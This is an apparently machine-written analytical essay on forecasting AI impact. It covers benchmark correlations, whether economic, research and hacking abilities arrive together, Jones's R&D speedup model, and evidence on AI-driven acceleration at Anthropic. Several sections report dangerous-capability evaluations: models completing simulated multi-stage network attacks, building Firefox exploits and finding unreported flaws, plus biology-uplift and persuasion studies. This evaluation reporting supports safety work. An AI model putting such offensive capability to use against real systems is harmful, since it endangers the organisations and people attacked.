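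The employers would judge the results by what the position is supposed to achieve, such as accurate accounts or customers who stay. They would also record the cost of mistakes and every hour that a person spent helping the AI. Without a record of that help, an AI that depended on colleagues could seem to be working alone. Employers replace software when a better version appears, so they should be free to upgrade the AI during the trial.

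A trial like this would be expensive because it covers 25 years of work, and some employers would refuse the risk. Smaller experiments are easier. In one, described in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about park and water projects before they go out to bid. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. No grader has to judge whether the business meets the $20,000 target, but a single business can succeed or fail by luck.

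With 50 positions, luck would matter less. If AI did well in the jobs where it had scored highly on the samples, but badly in the others, forecasters could use sample scores to estimate the share of automatable jobs. If it failed in most jobs even after scoring above 90%, the critics would be right, and the employers' records would show whether it had failed at finding information, dealing with people or avoiding serious mistakes.

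## Do economic, research and security abilities arrive together?

Even a perfect test of which jobs AI can do would measure only one of the abilities that forecasters care about. If AI learned to do most jobs, automate AI research and carry out serious cyberattacks at about the same time, that test or almost any other broad measure could be a proxy for all three. If these abilities arrive years apart, each benefit or danger needs its own measure. Kokotajlo's argument against economic output did not need to settle whether they arrive together, because he thought output was a poor guide either way, but anyone choosing a measure has to answer that question.

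### Correlations between benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how at least 15 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means both benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

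Much of this agreement could reflect when the models were released. Fifteen-year-olds are taller than six-year-olds and know more words, so height and vocabulary are strongly correlated across a whole school, but among ten-year-olds height is a poor guide to vocabulary. Similarly, Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. METR's time horizons cover models from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, so they would correlate with nearly anything that has improved since 2019. A forecaster also needs to know whether models released within a few months of each other rank similarly across benchmarks, and there is much less data on that.

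Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the same pattern using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This sum, called the first component, accounted for about half of the variation. All the weights were positive and fairly similar, at 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science, 0.23 for fixing software bugs and 0.19 for the hardest FrontierMath problems. A model that scores highly on the first component therefore tends to do well on all the benchmarks.

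The second component was only borderline significant. Models that score highly on it are good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". The other components looked like noise.

One factor explains half the variation, but none of the benchmarks with large weights on it tests hacking, laboratory work or persuasion. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, which could make the models' profiles look more alike than they are. Other factor analyses disagree about how many factors there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, in 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one. The blog attributes such conflicts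 partly to sets of tests that are not diverse enough.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) stresses that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has. An AI could learn to do many things without being general in this sense. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, and that ability is the only thing developers can raise. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers improve all of them because customers want them.

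In the deep world, forecasters would expect better accounting software to also be better at designing viruses, even if nobody intended it. In the contingent world, an ability could lag for years because nobody paid to improve it, or jump ahead because one developer did. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic focused on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The large sums developers spend on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, although training on one kind of task could improve performance on others.

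### Why correlated abilities can arrive years apart

A correlation between two abilities across models means that models better at one are usually better at the other, but it doesn't show how good any model is at either. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) tested 15 models on 480 questions about professional knowledge, such as the recommended limit on anaesthetic gas in a vet's operating room, across 116 occupations. Among the models also tested on GDPval, the two tests gave very similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.90. But the best models scored about 78% on questions for healthcare practitioners and only around 40% on those for office and administrative staff. GPT-5.4 scored 60% overall but zero on the questions for actuaries.

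With about four questions per occupation, a score of zero could be chance. The gap between healthcare and office work is less likely to be. If both kinds of work required a score of 75%, the best models would already have the knowledge needed for healthcare but fall far short for office work, even if better models consistently scored higher on both.

Even if a single ability determines scores on every task, models can master some tasks years before others. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose that writing exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) has a difficulty of 145 and keeping a company's accounts has a difficulty of 173. If capability rises by 14 points a year, models will reach 50% on accounts two years after they reach it on exploits.

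Dangerous uses may also require less reliability than jobs do. An AI that breaks into a network in 3 attempts out of 10 has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, if the attempts are independent and nobody reacts to the failures. An AI that got 3 tax returns out of 10 right would be useless to an accountant. AI could therefore become useful to attackers long before it became useful to employers, even if it were equally skilled at both kinds of work. Being able to retry helps less where each attempt is slow and expensive, as in a biology laboratory.

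### Hacking and ordinary work in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for cyberattacks much as METR does for software. In the tests described in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, models have to find and exploit security weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the 80% horizon was doubling every 8 months, and revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both trends.

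Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, on every attempt, so the tests could no longer measure how much longer a task it could handle. It did this even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, which AISI considers fairly low. AISI is cautious about the exact numbers because it has timed few people on the longest tasks.

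Leaving out Mythos Preview, AISI calculates that METR's 80% time horizon for software has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's own figure of 4.7 months for hacking. The growth rate alone doesn't suggest that AI is improving faster at hacking than at other computer work. One would expect similar rates if the two draw on many of the same skills.

A larger gap appears when the same models do other kinds of work. AISI built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. Mythos Preview was the first AI to complete the attack, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer one succeeded in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 also succeeded in 3 of 10 but passed only 6.3% of the freelance projects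 in the Remote Labor Index.

GPT-6 Astra shows a similar contrast between security ability and ordinary work. OpenAI rated it Critical for cyberattacks in September 2026 (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Experts had tested it against a well-protected browser, where it found unknown flaws and combined them to run commands on the computer itself. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the solutions might have leaked into its training data, OpenAI made a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. While working on these, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Yet when Epoch AI gave Astra 11 of its staff's ordinary tasks, Epoch would have rejected or revised every result.

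These comparisons probably exaggerate the gap. Most Remote Labor Index projects involve images, sound or 3D models, which are difficult for AI for reasons unrelated to security. AISI's simulated networks are small, no defenders respond to the attack, and the AI starts with access to the network and a stated objective. AISI has since built a network with antivirus software and other basic protections, and no model it has tested has completed it. The Critical rating is OpenAI's own judgement. But AI agents broke into real organisations' systems in 2026, so the evidence of security ability doesn't come only from simulations.

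### Two models with the same general score

When two abilities are measured with different tests, one may look stronger only because its test was easier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 allows a cleaner comparison, between two models with similar general capability. On Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Anthropic also considers them comparable at AI R&D. But the two models differ considerably at some security tasks, and Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity.

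| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at least a crash in open-source software | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Built a full exploit for flaws in Firefox | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Completed attacks with several stages | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. Their general scores alone gave no reason to expect this difference. But Opus 5 also produced six times as many full exploits for Firefox as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, without any deliberate training in cybersecurity. Anthropic thinks this increase probably came from general improvement. General progress therefore seems to improve hacking ability considerably, and something about Mythos 5, possibly specialised training, adds more.

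However, AISI found Opus 5 and Mythos 5 about equally capable of attacking small, weakly protected networks in its tests. Opus 5 completed the 32-step attack in 8 of 10 attempts. The models may differ mainly in how well they write exploits, which matters less on a network full of reused passwords and outdated software.

Mythos 5 and Opus 5 did about equally well on Anthropic's automated biology tests, but not on a longer protein-design project. Anthropic gave each model a $10,000 budget and 24 hours. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one of its two tries and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are very few, but the result suggests that short tests can miss abilities that matter in long projects.

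As a precaution, Anthropic assumes that Opus 5 has reached its CB-1 threshold, for known biological and chemical weapons. It concludes that the model has not reached CB-2, for novel weapons, or the threshold for automated AI research. A forecaster who treated "dangerous capability" as a single event would have to decide which of these thresholds to count.

### Biology and persuasion

Security abilities also differ by field. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks but only High for biology and chemistry, and the evidence on biology is much more mixed. On a set of virology questions that include images, experts averaged 22% and Opus 5 scored 59%. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet.

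A randomised trial with mid-2025 models found no clear evidence that AI helps novices carry out a plan in the laboratory. The 153 participants tried to complete a series of tasks modelled on making a virus. About four of those who could use AI finished (5.2%), compared with about five of those who had only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate or that it made people considerably less likely to succeed. It does suggest that the models of the time did not enable most novices to do this kind of work competently, but it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

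AI already seems to be better than experts at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Neither result shows that AI could persuade a government to trust an unsafe system, which is closer to what Kokotajlo fears. Still, a forecaster who judged the danger from AI by the biology trial would have reached a very different conclusion from one who used the persuasion study.

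The three kinds of evidence also use different standards. AISI rates hacking tasks by how long they take an expert, the biology trial compared novices with other novices, and Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professionals. These different standards could explain part of the apparent difference between the abilities.

### How little the key occupations weigh

Economic, research and security abilities can arrive at different times, so it matters how much each one affects a measure based on jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly 155 million jobs in the United States. Dingel and Neiman estimate that people could do 37% of them from home, which would be about 57 million.

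Official statistics don't separate researchers at the leading AI companies from other computer scientists. Cotra refers to thousands of people, so 10,000 is a generous round number. The bureau counts about 180,000 information security analysts. Most of them defend systems, but attackers need much of the same knowledge.

| Occupation | Workers | Share of the 57 million jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at leading AI companies | 10,000 (assumed) | 0.02% |
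| Information security analysts | 180,000 | 0.3% |

Suppose AI can do 20% of remote jobs and then learns to do all the work of AI researchers. The share of remote jobs it can do rises from 20% to 20.02%. If it learns to do all the work of security analysts instead, the share rises to 20.3%. Weighting jobs by pay helps only slightly, because even if AI researchers earn ten times as much as the average remote worker, they account for less than 0.2% of total remote pay. A single project counts for 0.4% of the Remote Labor Index, so a test with that many projects could not detect either change.

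In practice the measure would probably move further, because an AI that could do all of an AI researcher's work could also do many programming and data-analysis jobs. But this argument depends on which skills overlap, and a forecaster who relies on the job count is already assuming that overlap.

A 99% threshold would almost force the job count to include AI researchers and security analysts. At that level, AI may fail at only 570,000 of the 57 million jobs. The two occupations together have 190,000 workers, so they could in principle all be among the exceptions. But AI would then have to be able to replace nearly all software engineers, statisticians and network administrators while being unable to do the very similar work of these two occupations. That seems unlikely, unless research judgment turns out to be exceptionally hard to automate.

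Reaching a lower threshold doesn't guarantee research or security abilities. AI could reach 20% by doing 11 million jobs in customer service, bookkeeping and similar fields without being able to improve an AI model or break into a computer system. Even at 50%, it could fail at more than 28 million jobs, including those of every researcher and security specialist in the country.

The defence also concerns only what AI can do by the time it reaches 99%, not when it acquired each ability. If OpenAI's rating of Astra is right, AI reached a critical level of hacking while the best published result on the Remote Labor Index was below 16%. A forecaster who waited for 99% before concluding that AI could hack at that level might be years late.

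### Which abilities the evidence connects

The best-supported link is between software engineering and hacking. AI time horizons on the two have grown at similar rates, and Opus 5 became much better at hacking without deliberate training for it. Coding progress is a reasonable rough guide to cyber risk, though it may miss a jump like the one at Mythos 5. Software engineering also seems closely connected to the engineering part of AI research, since much of that work is coding. Its link to research judgment is weaker. Anthropic says AI speeds up its work mainly by doing engineering, and much less by improving research decisions.

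There is little evidence connecting these abilities to office work, laboratory work or persuasion. The benchmark correlations are suggestive, but they come mostly from mathematics, coding and reasoning tests and from models released at very different times. AISI or another outside tester could get better evidence by giving every major new model the same set of tests within a few weeks of its release. The set would include a simulated network attack, freelance projects, open-ended AI research and writing laboratory protocols. After about 20 models, researchers could check whether models released in the same six months still ranked in a similar order on each test. They could also set a threshold for each ability in advance and record when a model first passed it, which would directly show the delays between abilities.

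Researchers need to run a larger biology trial with current models. To have an 80% chance of detecting that AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6%, they would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as in the trial with mid-2025 models.

To test the deep and contingent explanations, a developer could take two copies of a model, train one further in writing exploits, and then compare them on bookkeeping, protein design and persuasion. If the extra training improved all of these, the abilities would share something deeper than developers' priorities. If it improved only hacking, a developer could make dangerous hacking ability arrive years earlier without changing the measures that most forecasters watch.

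## Does automating AI research speed it up?

Research might not get faster as AI does more of it, though forecasters who watch AI research for early signs of acceleration assume that it does. AI could take over a large share of the work but leave the slowest part to people, or do its share so inefficiently that nobody saves much time.

### Jones's model of research

The economist Benjamin Jones turned this problem into a model. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks, each of which a person or a machine performs. Machines include AI as well as equipment such as microscopes. Three quantities determine how much AI speeds up progress:

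- γ is the share of tasks that machines can do.
- *M* is how productive machines are, on average, at those tasks.
- θ is the strength of the bottlenecks.

Progress depends on a kind of average of the output *r* from every task:

rate of progress ∝ (average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ)

If θ were 1, this would be an ordinary average, and good work on one task could make up for poor work on another. Jones assumes that θ is below zero, so the weakest tasks matter most. If two equally important tasks both start with an output of 1 and AI makes one of them infinitely productive, the average rises only to 2 when θ is −1, as in the basic bottleneck formula. When θ is −1/2, a weaker bottleneck, it rises to 4.

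In the model, a laboratory can also move money to wherever it helps most. In Jones's example, a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines and the rest on people. If the machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, the bottleneck formula would give a speedup of 1.5. But the laboratory could then spend the saved third on more people, which would multiply the speedup by another 1.5, for a total of 2.25. With θ at −1/2, the total would be about 3.4.

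AI can also take over tasks from people. The full formula is

speedup = [*s* × λ^(−*b*) × (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ(1 − *s*)]^(−1/*b*), where *b* = θ/(θ − 1).

Here *s* is the initial share of the budget spent on machines, λ is how many times more productive the machines become, and ρ is the fraction of their tasks that people keep. Jones sets *s* at 1/3 and γ at 1/2. In this example, AI takes over half of the people's tasks and machines become ten times as productive.

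With strong bottlenecks (θ = −1), *b* is 1/2. The first term in the brackets is 0.158 and the second is 0.333, so the speedup is 1/0.491², or about 4.1. With weaker bottlenecks (θ = −1/2), *b* is 1/3, the terms add up to 0.565, and the speedup is 1/0.565³, or about 5.5.

| What happens to the machines | Speedup, θ = −1 | Speedup, θ = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| They take over all of people's tasks but become no more productive | 2.25x | 3.4x |
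| They take over half of people's tasks and become 10 times as productive | 4.1x | 5.5x |
| They take over half of people's tasks and become infinitely productive | 9x | 27x |
| They take over 90% of people's tasks and become infinitely productive | 225x | 3,375x |

As the first row shows, the share of research that AI does is not a good enough measure on its own, because it could reach 100% while progress became little more than twice as fast. But a very large speedup still requires a high share. With θ at −1, progress can't become ten times as fast until machines take over about half of people's tasks, however good the machines are.

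Jones thinks θ is often close to −1. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the median was about −1. However, they compared teams of different people, so the estimate may not apply to replacing people with AI. Jones also points out that computers can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much.

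A speedup can also fade because of diminishing returns. In one version of the model, a one-off doubling of research output doubles the technology's growth rate at first, but by the time the technology is twice as good, the growth rate has returned to its original level. AI research can avoid this only if each improvement in AI adds enough research to offset the growing difficulty of making further improvements. Cunningham and others concluded that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to do this.

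### The dispute over computing power

Jones expects AI to speed up a field like software design enormously, because nearly all the work is thinking, and a field like particle physics much less, because it depends on experiments. AI research involves both thinking and experiments, and the experiments run on expensive chips that a million extra AI researchers would have to share.

If a company spends half its research budget on computing power for experiments, and AI does everything else instantly and for free, progress in Jones's model could become at most 4 times as fast with θ at −1, or 8 times with θ at −1/2. Even those limits assume the company can spend its savings on more chips. If it can't get any more, the limits fall to 2 and 4.

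Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives some reasons to take the bottleneck seriously. Checking a change to a full-size training run takes an expensive experiment, so AI can't try thousands of changes and keep the best, as it can with code that is easy to check. It would have to choose experiments as well as the top researchers do, which Greenblatt thought was at least several years away at the rate AI's judgment was improving. According to thezvi, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

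The reply is that researchers can find ways to learn more from the same chips. Greenblatt himself thinks that if AI became vastly superhuman at work that takes few resources to check, it might speed up progress through many small experiments. AI can also make experiments run faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the result depends on how inefficient the original code is, so nobody should expect a 52-fold gain in real training.

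In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power, a measure called the elasticity of substitution. Their first estimate was about 2.6. At that value, extra AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, and the speedup would have no ceiling. Their second estimate was about zero, which would make extra researchers useless without more chips.

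The second estimate assumes that useful experiments need more computing power as the largest models grow. If a leading model takes ten times as much computing power to train as the last one, a company with ten times as many chips can run only as many full-scale experiments as before. Both sides of the dispute can therefore cite the same data, because they disagree about whether small experiments are informative about large models.

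### What the AI companies count

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on research automation. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI R&D its Claude models perform. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the work on Epoch AI's scale, up from less than 1% in February, as Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*. In over 90% of Anthropic's AI R&D, Claude at least did large chunks of the work under close direction, but it did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype based on Slack messages and other internal documents.

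The figure for code is a much narrower measure. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Executives have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be too low, because the company can't always tell which lines Claude wrote, and other software generated some of the rest.

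Neither percentage shows whether people are getting more done. Anthropic also reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the extra code is for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to do it, so the fixes didn't save the company four years of work.

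OpenAI counts the tasks its agents complete, which doesn't measure how much time they save researchers. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. An agent still saves most of a day if the intervention takes a researcher five minutes, but it may save very little if the researcher has to rethink the approach.

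### Why more automation may bring little speed

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. The company judges this by whether the pace of progress has doubled and remained at least that fast. In September 2026 it found no sustained doubling. According to thezvi, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before. These findings may seem inconsistent with AI leading a quarter of the research and writing most of the code.

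Jones's formula shows how both can be true. If AI takes over 26% of the tasks that people do, with θ at −1 and his other starting values, the speedup depends on how productive machines are at those tasks. Progress becomes about 1.2 times as fast if they are no more productive than at their old tasks, and about 4.1 times as fast if they are infinitely productive. The measured share alone is therefore compatible with any speedup in between, including 1.5. The calculation can't predict Anthropic's speedup, because the starting values describe research in general and people still supervise the work Claude leads.

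Automation also creates new bottlenecks. Anthropic found that human review became one because people couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it. Its staff also came up with far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue. Anthropic has since introduced an automated reviewer, which it calculates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. If AI review becomes reliable enough, the review bottleneck could be gone by next year, and progress could speed up even if the share of code written by AI didn't grow.

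### METR's estimate of the pace

METR's estimate that the pace had roughly doubled came two months after Anthropic's finding. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. The main evidence, the 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's capabilities index, has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

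The two findings conflict less than they seem to. METR's interval includes the speedup of 1.5 in Anthropic's September system card, and METR's data included newer models that Anthropic had not released. A later system card, for Haiku 5.5, put the speedup at 1.7, and METR attributed its own higher figure to the unreleased models, according to Infobae. Estimates would rise this way if the acceleration were still growing. However, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thinks Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration at the time, so newer data doesn't fully explain the difference.

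METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It also saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. However, its researchers had changed their minds about this several times and had little confidence in the conclusion.

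These findings count against the strictest version of the computing bottleneck, in which extra research labour is useless without more chips, but they don't refute the weaker versions. A company can devote more chips to experiments even if the number it uses for training grows no faster than before. A doubling is also within the limit of 2 in the example where θ is −1 and the company can't get more chips.

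The benchmark scores may exaggerate the change, and not only because they rely on easily checked tasks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, or that Anthropic may have understated it. Either would make later progress look faster by comparison.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but said publishing what drives the speedup could help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He also promised that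 Anthropic would report where it stands against its safety policy. Ajeya Cotra thinks, from her own reading of METR's report, that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

### Trials and case studies

METR's best-known randomised trial of whether AI speeds up software developers is now out of date, because it used the AI tools of early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

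In newer data that METR mentions in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI and newly recruited developers took about 4% less, but neither result was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The follow-up therefore shows that the 2025 slowdown is out of date, but not how large the speedup has become. Such trials may also be getting harder to run, since the developers who gain most from AI are the least willing to work without it.

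The first trial is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity. In March 2026, the median respondent in a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff thought they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's research. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence.

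Tests of complete research projects have had conflicting results, perhaps because some are much easier to score than others. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and created the scoring system, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

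In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers behind two projects to judge what agents produced on the same questions. The agents did the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. Two cases can't establish a general failure rate, but the contrast with Anthropic's experiment fits Greenblatt's view that AI does much better when it can check its progress against a score than when it has to judge for itself whether a finding is worthwhile.

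OpenAI's data on real work may support a similar conclusion. Ramez Naam interprets it as showing that the success rates of OpenAI's agents on research tasks stayed roughly flat while benchmark scores kept rising. If he is right, the benchmarks behind METR's estimate could overstate how much the models have improved at research, unless success rates stayed flat only because staff gave the agents harder tasks.

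### The best measure so far

The figures for Anthropic allow a rough comparison between measures of automation and the pace of progress.

| Measure | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI R&D that Claude leads | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Share of merged code that Claude writes | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 1x (2024) | 8x (second quarter of 2026) |
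| Staff estimates of their own output | 4x (March 2026) | 12x (October 2026) |
| Pace of progress on benchmarks | 1x (before October 2025) | 1.9x (since October 2025) |

Code merged per engineer has best tracked the pace of AI progress so far, at least in timing. It stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026, while benchmark progress sped up from October 2025. The share of code Claude writes also rose early, but it is now too high to rise much further. The share of research Claude leads was still below 1% in February 2026, four months after the acceleration began, so a forecaster who relied on it would have noticed the acceleration late.

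In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR later found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, a kind of help that a measure of autonomy can miss.

Code per engineer is still a poor guide to the size of the speedup, because it rose eightfold while the pace of progress roughly doubled. The comparison also covers only one speedup at one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic made code per engineer a target, its engineers could raise it by merging unneeded code.

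### What would settle the question

Data from the next year or two could settle much of the dispute if companies published the pace of progress, the share of research that AI leads, and the computing power they use for experiments. If AI led 75% of Anthropic's research and progress was still only twice as fast as before October 2025, something else would clearly be limiting progress. If progress became four times as fast while computing power for experiments grew no faster than before, the claim that computing power is a strong bottleneck would be very hard to defend.

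Measuring the pace of progress would require something better than scores on easily checked tasks. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity after pretraining has improved over time, and has asked other companies to do the same. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Using perplexity doesn't require choosing a set of tasks, but it misses anything developers improve in later stages of training, including much of what makes a model useful as an agent.

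A company could get an answer sooner with an experiment. Jones suggests estimating θ by deliberately varying research inputs and measuring the output. An AI company could randomly assign some research teams a lot of AI help and others very little, then give half the teams in each group twice as much computing power for experiments. After six months, it would count how many of each team's ideas improved a full-size model. If teams with more AI help did much better even without the extra computing power, AI labour could partly replace computing power. If they did better only with the extra computing power, computing power would be the bottleneck, and the share of research that AI performs could keep rising with little effect on progress.

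## How far do economic effects lag behind capability?

Even if automated research makes AI improve faster, the rest of the economy may take years to show it. A long delay makes economic measures poor early signs of impact, but capability measures could still be used to forecast it if the delay were constant. For example, if AI learned to do some kind of work in 2027 and output always responded five years later, a forecaster who saw the 2027 test results could predict the effect for 2032. A variable delay makes capability measures poor forecasts of impact. If the delay were one year in some industries and fifteen in others, the same test results would put the effect anywhere between 2028 and 2042.

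### Where the delay comes from

Unreliability can keep a company from using AI long after it starts to do well on tests. Suppose AI saves $25 on each invoice it handles correctly, but each mistake costs $1,000. It is worth using only if it fails on less than about 2.4% of invoices. If it fails on 16% now and the failure rate halves every year, its success rate rises from 84% to 92%, 96% and then 98% over three years. The company gains nothing until the third year, when it might hand over all its invoices at once.

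People can catch AI's mistakes by checking its work, but the more work AI does, the more there is to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests, which are sets of code changes that colleagues review before merging them. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The company coped mostly by having AI review the changes. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, but that measure misses faults nobody has found yet.

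Reorganising work around a new technology takes longer than buying it, as factory owners discovered with electricity. When developers at one company started using AI, they submitted about 12% more pull requests at first and about twice as many after nine months. The gain averaged 44% in code projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the gain in older projects was too small to distinguish from chance. Many businesses have barely begun to reorganise. In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 owners who had taken its US small-business course, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

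Regulation can delay the use of even very capable AI, for instance where the law requires a licensed person to approve the work. The length of the delay is hard to measure. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that six in ten small businesses worry about lawsuits and compliance costs from differing state laws on privacy and AI (Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*), but they may use AI anyway. Health care is heavily regulated, yet Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that 27.6% of health and social care businesses used AI in autumn 2026, compared with 24.6% of all US businesses. These businesses may use AI mainly for paperwork, where fewer rules apply, so the figure is weak evidence of how soon AI will treat patients.

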